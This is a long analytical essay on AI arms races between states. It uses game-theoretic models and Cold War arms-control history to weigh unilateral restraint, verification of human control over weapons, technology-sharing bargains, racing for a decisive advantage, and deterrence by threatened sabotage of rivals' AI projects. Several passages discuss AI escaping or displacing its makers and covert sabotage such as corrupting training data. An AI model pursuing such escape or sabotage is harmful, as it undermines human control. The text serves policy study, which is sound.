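A state that stops alone loses much less if its rivals then stop too. Its restraint may convince them that it does not plan to attack. Even if they remain suspicious, they have less to fear, because an army that waits an hour for a signature is less dangerous than one that fires within seconds. If the state makes clear that it will keep holding back only if its rivals do the same, they also have something to gain by following.

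In a stag hunt, each state prefers restraint as long as the others also hold back, so a rival will follow if it is assured that the first state will keep holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even when the others hold back, so the rival must also expect its own restraint to lead to more restraint from others later.

### Small steps and costly signals

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published a plan for how one state could move first to reduce tensions, called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a series of conciliatory steps in advance, presents them as deliberate policy and invites the other side to respond in some form. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes rules from his book, which say that the steps should cover different fields and places, that their risk should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated,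 and that the government should persist for a considerable time even if it gets no answer. Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) adds that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed.

Those two requirements conflict, because a hostile state can also take a step that requires little sacrifice and is easy to reverse. Kydd (2000) worked out in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can still reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

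Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each state is either benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma, and knows only its own type. In the second round, a state of either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it alone cooperates. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if only the other does, while a hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if only the other does. The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in that round. Before the first round, each state thinks there is a probability t that the other is benign.

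Suppose that benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones do not. A hostile state that pretended to be benign would get α less in the first round, whichever type it faced, and 2 more in the second if the other state was benign and believed it. Pretending is therefore not worthwhile if α is at least 2t, where t is the probability that the other state is benign. A benign state that cooperates gains α in the first round and 2 in the second if the other state is also benign, and loses α if the other is hostile. It will cooperate if t(α + 2) is at least (1 − t)α. When t is below one half, this means that α can be at most 2t/(1 − 2t).

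If t is one third, the stakes of the first step must be between two thirds and twice those of the second. If t is 10 per cent, the range narrows to between 20 and 25 per cent of the second step's stakes. Kydd emphasises that a suitable first step always exists in this model. However, two states that deeply distrust each other have to judge its size very precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. The players knew how likely their partner was to be benign. When the first round had the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of cooperative moves came from benign players, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was benign. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 per cent came from benign players, but benign players cooperated less often because they had more to lose. Pairs of benign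 players cooperated most in the second round when the first round had intermediate stakes, as the model predicts.

However, players cooperated much less often than the model predicts. When each player had only a one in three chance of being benign, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. Governments have better information and more time than students in a laboratory, but they have far more to lose by trusting the wrong rival.

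In the delegation race, a state is benign if k, the harm from losing control of its own government, exceeds g, its gain from delegating alone. To show that it is benign, it must refrain from delegating where a state that wanted to exploit others would delegate. Bringing officials back to the tax office would prove very little, since an aggressor doesn't need an automated tax office. Requiring an officer to approve every attack by long-range drones, while leaving air defences automated, would be more convincing, because it would deprive an aggressor of a surprise attack but be much less of a handicap to a state that only wanted to defend itself.

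### A trial year of restraint

Signals cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma in which both states would exploit a trusting partner, but repeated play may. The earlier illustrative game, with g = 3, l = 4 and k = 2, can be repeated every year, with each year's payoff worth 90 per cent of the previous year's. If both states have delegated, each loses 2 a year. One could then put its officials back in charge for a year to see what the other does.

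During that year it loses 4, which is 2 more than it would have lost without the trial. If the rival then follows for good, the state is better off by 2 in every later year, which is worth 1.8 + 1.62 + 1.458 and so on, adding up to 18. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is more than 2 in 18, or about 11 per cent.

The rival gains 1 in the trial year, when it alone delegates. If it then refuses to follow and the first state goes back to delegating, the rival loses 2 a year from then on. It does much better by following, provided it believes the first state will otherwise resume delegating. If the first state promised never to delegate again, the rival would have no such incentive to follow, because it could keep gaining 1 a year indefinitely. Osgood's advice to persist even when the rival does not reciprocate therefore suits a stag hunt, in which persistence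 builds trust, better than a prisoner's dilemma.

Longer restraint is also harder to justify. If the rival will decide only after three years, the chance that it follows must exceed 37 per cent for restraint to be worthwhile. If it will decide only after six years, the chance must exceed 88 per cent, and with seven years restraint would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to follow.

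These figures assume that the state can safely resume delegating. If the trial year carried a 5 per cent chance of a defeat with a loss of 40, the expected loss would rise by 2 and the required chance would rise from 11 to about 22 per cent. The expense of rebuilding human offices also raises the required chance. A state can reduce both the risk and the expense by starting with decisions that it still has trained officials to make, in places where a rival could not win a war by exploiting a slower response.

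Once both states have stopped, restraint is fairly stable. Under the payoffs used earlier, a state that delegates in secret ends up better off only if it can hide this for more than ten years.

### If the race can end suddenly

Repeated dealings between states protect an agreement only if the states can punish cheating later. Some people conclude that no pause in the race to develop AI can last, because the first state to build superintelligence could end the contest before any rival responded. Whether this follows depends on how likely such a sudden end is.

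Suppose first that the race may end in any year for reasons that neither state controls, and that its earlier choices no longer matter afterwards. A state then gives less weight to the future. The payoffs of the illustrative game give these results:

| Chance each year that the race ends | Chance of an answer needed to justify a trial year | How soon a state must catch a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | Within 10 years |
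| 10% | 23% | Within 5 years |
| 30% | 59% | Within 2 years |
| 50% | A trial never pays | Within 1 year |

Two states that are already holding back can continue to do so even if the race has a 50% chance of ending each year, provided each would notice cheating within a year. But if both are already delegating, one state's trial of restraint would not lead to mutual restraint at those odds. Two states that expect the race to end early should therefore agree to restraint before they start racing, which matches what Abraham and colleagues found for countries facing a shared catastrophe.

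Cheating is harder to deter when it could win the race outright. If a state racing in secret has a 5 per cent chance each year of winning a prize worth 100, its rival must catch it within two years, instead of ten, to deter it. If the chance is above about 14 per cent a year, even catching it after one year is too late.

But this calculation assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If there is an even chance that it loses control and suffers a disaster valued at −200, the expected value of the prize is −50, and the state has no reason to seek it, secretly or openly. The claim that no pause can last is therefore persuasive only for states that expect a quick, hidden and safe victory. Governments may well expect one, and a government that underestimates the danger will still see a reason to seek the prize.

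Another version of the argument assumes that nobody can estimate how likely a rival is to cheat. A government might then choose the option whose worst result it would regret least. It would bitterly regret pausing if its rival won, but it would also regret racing into an avoidable disaster. With a prize of 100 and a disaster of 200, this rule favours pausing.

In the delegation race, which has no finishing line, the sudden ending to fear is a war won by surprise.

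### What happened when states went first

The historical evidence on going first concerns weapons rather than AI. President Kennedy came close to following Osgood's plan in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. The two governments soon agreed on a teleprinter "hotline" and that summer signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests. The Belfer Center says both sides also cut their production of nuclear material for weapons, their defence budgets and their troops in central Europe.

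Kennedy may not have had Osgood's plan, GRIT, in mind. The Belfer Center describes him as familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood, a researcher on arms control, notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy sent by someone in Michigan. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. By autumn the exchange had stalled. West Germany objected, and the Soviet Union began to propose its own steps, which the Americans would have had to answer without knowing where the exchange would lead. Neither side gave up much under the treaty either, because both could still test underground.

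The United States took a much larger step on biological weapons when it announced the end of its offensive programme on 25 November 1969. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, and in April 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. But *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities and the capacity to start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Britain had proposed on-site inspections in its draft of the treaty, but the American and Soviet negotiators had taken them out.

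American intelligence had also undermined the signal by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to tell the Soviet Union that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that this did not affect their decision. But the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas suggests that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). If so, the American first step failed partly because Soviet officials did not believe it had happened.

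Later leaders found the programme hard to close. Military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev about it. He knew it existed but denied this to Western leaders. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin promised to abolish it and dismiss the men who had run it, but did neither. A president who sincerely agreed to keep people in charge of military decisions might have similar trouble if the general staff preferred to leave those decisions to machines.

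The American renunciation therefore did not halt the race, but the United States stayed out of it without much difficulty. Soviet delivery systems could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its European allies were more exposed.

Gorbachev's first attempt to stop nuclear testing did not lead the United States to follow. He suspended Soviet tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. In a statement that December, the American government replied that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks (Reagan Library, 1985). It also wanted better verification and said it would need tests for as long as it relied on nuclear deterrence.

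According to Time, the Americans began to listen when Gorbachev offered to admit inspectors, but they still refused. He extended the nuclear test moratorium anyway, for the last time in August 1986 (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). American government analysts wrote in FBIS Trends (1986) that the extension seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States.

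In a secret memorandum of December 1986, senior Soviet officials wrote that their country's moratorium on nuclear testing had had "great importance in political terms" even though the United States had refused to join it (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*, 1986). They also feared that continuing it might harm Soviet security. By the Soviet government's count, the United States had by then carried out 24 tests during the moratorium (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Will End Freeze on Nuclear Arms Tests*, 1986). The Soviet Union said it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987, and it did so that February.

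Better inspections would have answered one of the American objections but not the last, because a government that wants to keep testing whatever its rival does will not follow even a sincere rival. The two sides had more in common on medium-range missiles, which they agreed in December 1987 to eliminate. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) describes that treaty's verification as groundbreaking and finds that most proposals for still more intrusive inspections came from the Soviet side.

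The quickest response to a large first step came in 1991. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range land-based missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. He acted without waiting for a treaty and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced closely matching measures on 5 October, and Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two countries withdrew thousands of warheads between them. Bidgood counts Bush, like Kennedy, among the presidents who used Osgood's approach.

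Whether the rival already had its own reasons to want the same thing explains these results better than the size of the first step does. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons in 1969 and got the worst response of all. In 1991 both governments feared losing track of warheads as the Soviet Union fell apart, and neither had much use for nuclear artillery any more. But in 1971 a small group of Soviet scientists and officers wanted the weapons for themselves, and in 1985 the American government wanted to keep testing. When Gorbachev announced another pause in testing in October 1991, much like the one in 1985, the Cold War was over, and the United States stopped its own tests a year later.

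Verification mattered less for getting a rival to reciprocate than for knowing whether it had really done so. Nobody inspected the withdrawals of 1991, and American officials have since questioned whether Russia kept all its promises. There are few cases, and relations between the two countries changed completely during this period, so we can't separate the effect of any single step from everything else.

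### Promises to keep people in charge of weapons

Governments have begun to make such promises about delegation itself. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that people would keep control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to make the same commitment. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is probably the clearest case of a state following a rival's first step toward restraint in the delegation race.

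The promise is also very modest. The two presidents did not define control or arrange any inspections, and they spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system could still interpret the radar warning and draft the options. They gave up little by making the promise, since a state whose weapons can survive an attack need not hurry. In Kydd's model, a hostile state would have made the same promise, so a rival can learn little from it about what either country would do with weapons for which speed matters more.

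Governments are discussing those weapons in Geneva, but more slowly. On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of talks, they agreed to begin work on international rules for autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to prepare a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), they did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had wanted a longer process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision does not yet restrain any state, and armies can buy and deploy many drones in those two years.

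The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that states do not need to trust each other to keep people in charge of lethal force, because a rule that a person must authorise every use of it would protect a state from its own machines whatever its rivals did. Each state would therefore have its own reason to follow the rule. A pause in AI development, by contrast, requires each state to give up an advantage in the hope that its rivals do the same.

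In the illustrative game, this means that k is larger than both g and l. That is plausible for nuclear weapons, and perhaps for any decision that could start a war, but it is wrong for a ship under missile attack, where waiting for a person could mean losing the ship. Amodei and the American officials who say that rivals may compel them to field autonomous weapons evidently do not think the rule is self-enforcing. Governments also would not have spent thirteen years discussing rules if each one stood to gain by adopting them alone. The argument is still useful for choosing where best to begin, because a state gives up little by keeping people in charge of decisions that could escalate a war, even if no other state follows.

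### Checking that a person decides

A treaty on delegation would be harder to verify than one on missiles. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They used a device that measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes this method and points out that no comparable measurement exists for AI. Methods for reading the inner workings of a model are not yet good enough to convince experts on both sides. Even a perfect reading of a model would not show whether an officer considers its advice or approves all of it.

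Other evidence could reveal some delegation to machines. If an air-defence battery always fires within two seconds, no person is deciding, and inspectors could learn this by watching an exercise. They could also compare the number of decisions with the number of officers on duty. An officer who takes thirty seconds over each target can approve 120 an hour, so a unit that attacks 1,000 targets an hour with two officers has delegated most of its decisions. Inspectors could also check records of how long officers take and how often they refuse. A state could defeat these checks by slowing its machines during inspections, seating idle officers in front of screens, or falsifying its records. It could also obey the rule in peacetime and drop it on the first day of a war.

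Computer chips might produce records that are harder to falsify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to fit AI chips with a second, tamper-resistant processor that could report what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. In principle, such a processor could block an order to fire until someone entered a code. This could show that a person had entered the code, but not that they had thought about the order first.

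Rival states would also have to trust the processor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the states could design it together and justify every choice, so that nobody could easily hide a weakness in it. Rivals that could not cooperate so closely might each build their own processor and put both in the same device, which would shut down if the two gave different results. Inspectors could watch the factories and take apart a random sample of finished chips. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, inspectors who examined one in every thousand chips produced would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

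If there were only ten such chips, the chance would be 1 per cent. This matters more for the delegation race than for the development race. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would need to compromise many chips to train a powerful model in secret, while a few might be enough to misuse an existing one. A state could also run a targeting system on older chips that lack the extra processor.

Verification can be far from perfect and still deter cheating. In the repeated game, a state that secretly delegates gains 1 a year but risks losing 18 if its rival finds out and delegates too. It is better off keeping its promise if the chance of discovery is more than 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent, a year. Disgruntled officers or an intercepted message might make discovery that likely. If secret delegation also gave the state a 5 per cent chance each year of winning a war worth 100, the chance of discovery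 would have to be about 35 per cent. States that cannot check each other that well would have to reduce the value of surprise, for instance by keeping fast weapons away from the border, since satellites can count weapons more easily than anyone can count delegated decisions.

A state has little need to verify whether a rival has automated its courts, tax offices and ministries, because it loses little if the rival does. The rival's own citizens have more reason to check. A right to question the official who made a decision and hear the reasons for it would give them better evidence than a foreign inspector could collect.

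### Sharing technology so that laggards stop

A leader can also offer its rivals something in return for stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain in the development race. Two states do research that brings useful discoveries and occasionally causes accidents that harm both. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the first state to reach it and lasting harm to the other. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the agreement, both go back to racing.

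Under this bargain, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to win, and only one of them is causing accidents. But when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain may work only if the leader is ahead by a particular amount. In one example, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard prefers to try to overtake it. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries.

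Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1, no gap between leader and laggard allowed a bargain, because the leader had less reason to prevent a race. This complicates the earlier idea that a laggard should stop because it has no hope of winning. Such a laggard may accept a bargain more readily, but it also has less to bargain with.

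Paying the laggard to stop research often works less well than sharing technology with it. The gap grows while the laggard takes the money and does no research, until the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Stafford and Trager find that a sharing deal sometimes survives even if the leader cannot tell whether the laggard is secretly doing research. A laggard that expects a long race may prefer free technology to an expensive secret programme that an accident could reveal.

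Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build the bomb, but only nine have it. The treaty was probably not the only reason, since many of these countries had allies with nuclear weapons. Some studies find that civilian nuclear assistance makes a country more likely to seek the bomb. But one of them also finds that countries that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

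In the delegation race, sharing better AI could backfire, because the laggard might use it to automate its own army. Sharing warning time would be more useful. If the leader gave a nervous neighbour continuous data from its satellites and radars, the neighbour's officers could see an attack coming early enough to decide for themselves how to respond. If this reduced l, the neighbour's loss from keeping people in charge when the leader has delegated, from 4 to 1.5, then with k = 2 the neighbour would do better to keep its officers. The leader could cut off the data if the neighbour dismissed them. But the neighbour would have to believe that the data would keep coming, and would still be true, on the day the leader decided to attack.

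## Whether one state can end the race by winning it or by force

If a state's rivals will not match its restraint, it could still try to halt the race without their consent. It might gain a decisive strategic advantage, so that no rival could threaten it, or it might threaten to wreck the AI projects of any state that keeps racing. Nearly everything written about these methods concerns the race to develop AI. Either method could end that race without slowing the rate at which governments hand decisions to AI.

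### The case for winning

A government that has delegated decisions may hesitate to return them to its officials because of l, the loss it would suffer as the only state that acts slowly. A decisive strategic advantage would remove that loss. If no foreign army could win by moving first, an officer could take an hour or a week to consider an order. The winner could also forbid other states from automating their forces. It would then have the powers of a world government, one of Assadi's three conditions, without needing anyone's agreement.

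Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for trying to win the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that he thought a lead of only months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents, if AI began to improve itself quickly. In his view, the leading state could use part of its lead to work on safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Amodei proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should first gain military superiority and then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support.

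Supporters of winning also argue that if some state is bound to gain such power, it should be one whose citizens can dismiss their government. Democracies have given up emergency arrangements after past victories. The British Parliament postponed the general election due in 1940 until the war in Europe was over. Britain voted within two months of Germany's surrender, and the voters removed Winston Churchill, who had led them through the war.

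### How large a lead would have to be

A state that gets to advanced AI first may not end the race if its lead is small. *Against Racing to AGI* imagines AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, where a state at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival can also stay close by stealing models. On an influential five-step scale of computer security, only the top step keeps out the best-equipped intelligence services, and in 2025 most observers put the leading AI companies on the second or third.

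Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to achieve its aims. In Iraq, the government fell within weeks and the failure came afterwards, during the occupation. Ending a delegation race would resemble an occupation more than an invasion, because the winner would have to know for decades how foreign armies and ministries make their decisions. Mateusz also finds that most advocates of racing never explain how the winner would use its lead.

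*Against Racing to AGI* starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. The paper then lowers the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because it is doubtful that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. With these changes, racing alone is no better than mutual restraint.

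Even so, a state with these revised payoffs should race if it has any doubt that its rival will hold back. Racing leaves it no worse off if the rival holds back and better off by 1 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the paper's further claim that when a state races, its rival becomes more likely to race too. If the rival has a 90 per cent chance of racing against a state that races, holding back is better only if it lowers that chance below 60 per cent.

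The closest historical test is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet programme, which Stalin accelerated after Hiroshima. Spies had passed on so much of the American design that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy. As late as 1948, American intelligence thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in 1953. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but the American government did not attempt them.

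The United States had only about fifty atomic bombs in 1948 and might not have been able to defeat the Soviet Union with them, so its monopoly was probably never a decisive strategic advantage. Superintelligence might provide one, since it could invent new weapons. But the winner would have to use its lead, or credibly threaten to, before its rivals caught up. A democracy that was unwilling to do this with atomic bombs might also be unwilling to do it with AI.

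### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the race's premises that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. They argue that if China understands this, it will see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival and may attack before the Americans finish it.

It is hard to see how the United States could avoid this danger. If China did not notice what was at stake, the United States would have no reason to race. American progress would be hard to hide because data centres of the necessary size are conspicuous. China might not attack if it expected to win, but it would probably expect that only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. The United States could not keep its lead if Chinese spies could steal its research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

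Rendall and colleagues include triggering a war in their "triple risk", along with losing the race and losing control of AI, but they think a preventive war less likely. They suspect that policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it existed, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The United States and China might also fight anyway over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

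If AI improves gradually, the leader has more time to learn how to control it, but rivals also have more time to copy it or attack. A sudden improvement may put the leader out of reach before anyone can respond, but the leader's methods of control may fail at the same time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the winner is most likely to lose control under the same conditions that would make its victory decisive.

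A government that kept control of its AI would face a third danger, because the AI would make a coup much easier. Anyone who controlled a system able to defeat foreign armies could also use it against domestic opponents. A race adds to this danger because the state must build the system quickly and in secret, without asking the public who should control it. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the winner would want a safety regime. In their view, the Trump administration, which has said it seeks "global AI dominance", has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue its makers' goals.

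A state that wanted to win and then put people back in charge would have to overcome all these obstacles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, an 80 per cent chance of doing so without a war, an 85 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI, and a 60 per cent chance that its government would afterwards give decisions back to people. Each step is likely to succeed, but the chance that all four do is only 24 per cent. A government that is certain its rival will race may still think that racing offers the best chance available.

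In an example from Katzke and Futerman, such a government might believe that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building it if the government does not. If the government considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. It would not build if an agreement reduced the chance of China doing so to below 10 per cent, which is why Katzke and Futerman see the race as a stag hunt.

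### Whether a winner could take decisions back

A state can win the development race without delegating much, since a large enough lead leaves time for human checks. Such a winner would still have the people and habits needed to keep government under human control, much as Britain still had the parties and polling stations it needed for its 1945 election. A state that won narrowly by removing officials wherever they slowed it down would have lost many of those people and habits.

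*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how that position could become hard to leave. Once AI systems set the pace of work, people need more AI to keep up. Essential services come to depend on the systems, as they now depend on the power grid, so switching them off would cause a collapse. People also lose the skills to take over. The paper presents this as a danger of automation in general, but it would be greatest in a state that had spent years automating everything its rivals might exploit.

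The length of the race would therefore matter. A ministry that lost 8 per cent of its experienced officials a year would still have 85 per cent of them after a two-year race, but only 19 per cent after a twenty-year one. A quick victory would preserve more of the human capacity to govern, but it would require the sudden progress that makes AI hardest to control.

The winner's rulers would also have to want to restore human control. Suppose that losing control does 6 units of harm to society, that the rulers bear a third of that harm, and that rebuilding the human offices costs the equivalent of 3 units. Victory has reduced l to zero, so society would gain 3 on balance by bringing its officials back. But the rulers would gain only 2 for an expense of 3, so they leave the decisions with AI. They also have less to fear from citizens whom they no longer need as soldiers or clerks. Winning removes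 the foreign reason for delegating to AI, but the domestic reasons, such as saving money and distrust of officials, remain.

The winner would also have to prevent anyone from restarting the race. It might need to watch every large data centre and army in the world and respond within hours to a secret project. A government would be tempted to give this work to AI, and it could hardly switch that system off without giving up its victory.

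*Against Racing to AGI* raises a more basic problem. AI gives a state a decisive strategic advantage only if a person or group remains in control of it, so if nobody does, no state has won. The paper mainly discusses AI that escapes its makers or gradually displaces them. But a cabinet that could no longer check what its own AI systems were doing would be little better off, because it would have no reliable way to order them to stop.

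### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state might instead halt the race by threatening to sabotage its rivals' projects, so that they gain nothing by racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the great powers can already deter one another from building superintelligence in this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state too far behind to win the race could still use this strategy, because it may be able to damage a data centre it could not build.

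The threatened actions escalate in steps. A state begins by spying on a rival's project. It can then covertly sabotage the project, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often, which may look like bad luck. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. A rival's bid for what the paper calls a strategic monopoly would trigger this escalation. The clearest sign of such a bid would be AI research that runs without people, because it could produce superintelligence too quickly for anyone else to react.

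A rival would yield because it could not protect its AI project. No existing defence can stop a hypersonic missile from hitting a data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and enemies could sabotage it during construction. The saboteur has a reason to act whether it expects the project to succeed or fail, because success would leave it at the mercy of the rival and failure would leave it at the mercy of an uncontrolled AI. A government that understands this should not spend heavily on a project that others will disable before it is finished.

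The threat works only if the other side believes it. Suppose a project costs its owner 30 and is worth 100 if completed. Completing it would harm a rival by 60, and a war would harm the rival by 1,000. These numbers and the chances below are invented.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of causing a war | Attacker's expected gain | Project's value to its owner if it expects the attack |
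|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30% | 1% | 8 | 40 |
| Missile strike | 80% | 10% | −52 | −10 |

The rival would carry out a cyberattack, but the prospect of one would not deter the owner. The owner would be deterred if it expected a missile strike, but the rival would lose by launching one. The threat of a missile strike becomes credible if the rival believes that the project would harm it by 200 instead of 60, because the strike then has an expected gain of 60. *Against Racing to AGI* also argues that such deterrence works only between governments that already believe that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive.

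Repeated cyberattacks might also be enough. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, the prospect of four would make the project not worth starting. But a defender learns from each attack, and *Against Racing to AGI* notes that countries with strong cyber forces have seldom caused damage that was both severe and precise, even in wartime. If data centres became well protected against hackers, missiles would be the only option left, which would make the arrangement much more dangerous.

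### What saboteurs can see

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can damage them. Satellites can find a huge data centre but cannot show whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site and report only whether it complies with the rules. It also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

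Mistakes could still be disastrous. A government might wrongly conclude that its rival was training a powerful system at a particular site and fire missiles at it. The two sides might also disagree about when research assisted by AI becomes research carried out by AI, and so whether anyone has crossed the line. As chips and methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach a given level, and they may be able to spread the work over many small sites. *Against Racing to AGI* expects sabotage to slow the race only temporarily. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not intend the standoff to last for decades either.

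Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows how force can drive a nuclear programme into secrecy. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built reactor near Baghdad before it had begun to operate. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack had mixed effects. Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no organised weapons programme. After the raid it started one in secret and switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was slower and harder but didn't need a large reactor that an enemy could easily find. By 1991 Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. Its defeat in the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

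Force has delayed nuclear programmes more reliably than it has ended them. Israel did gain time, and some later attacks have turned out better. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the programmes of Iran and North Korea. Germany never built a bomb, though sabotage was only one of several reasons. North Korea has nuclear weapons. Iran still had a nuclear programme when American aircraft bombed it in 2025, some fifteen years after a computer virus wrecked many of its centrifuges.

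None of the countries in these cases had nuclear weapons to retaliate with except North Korea, where the sabotage on that list was limited to cyberattacks. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, but did not do it. The two countries leading AI development are both nuclear powers, so an attacker would take a much greater risk than Israel did in 1981.

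### Whether sabotage could reach delegation

Threats of sabotage are poorly suited to stopping a state from delegating ordinary government work to AI, because there is little to target. A government that stops requiring an official's signature on an AI's decisions builds nothing that a satellite could photograph, and it may use the same computers as before. Delegation also has no final stage for an enemy to prevent. A saboteur who disabled the AI in a tax office would have to keep disabling it indefinitely, and would mostly hurt taxpayers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) identifies a related limit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which is that AI is a general-purpose technology.

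A rival would also have little reason to take the risk, because most of the harm from delegation falls on the citizens of the state that delegates. Automated armies are an exception, since they can threaten a neighbour. But disabling a neighbour's air defences looks like the start of an invasion, and the neighbour would probably respond as if to one.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not propose to stop delegation by force. Their scheme is meant to leave everyday AI services alone, and they want states to compete in making chips and drones and to use AI in military command while people keep meaningful control. If deterrence worked as they hope, it would slow the development race and shift some of the rivalry to the delegation race. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that removing AI from an army would endanger a nation whose rivals kept it, and its main proposal would leave this pressure to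 delegate in place.

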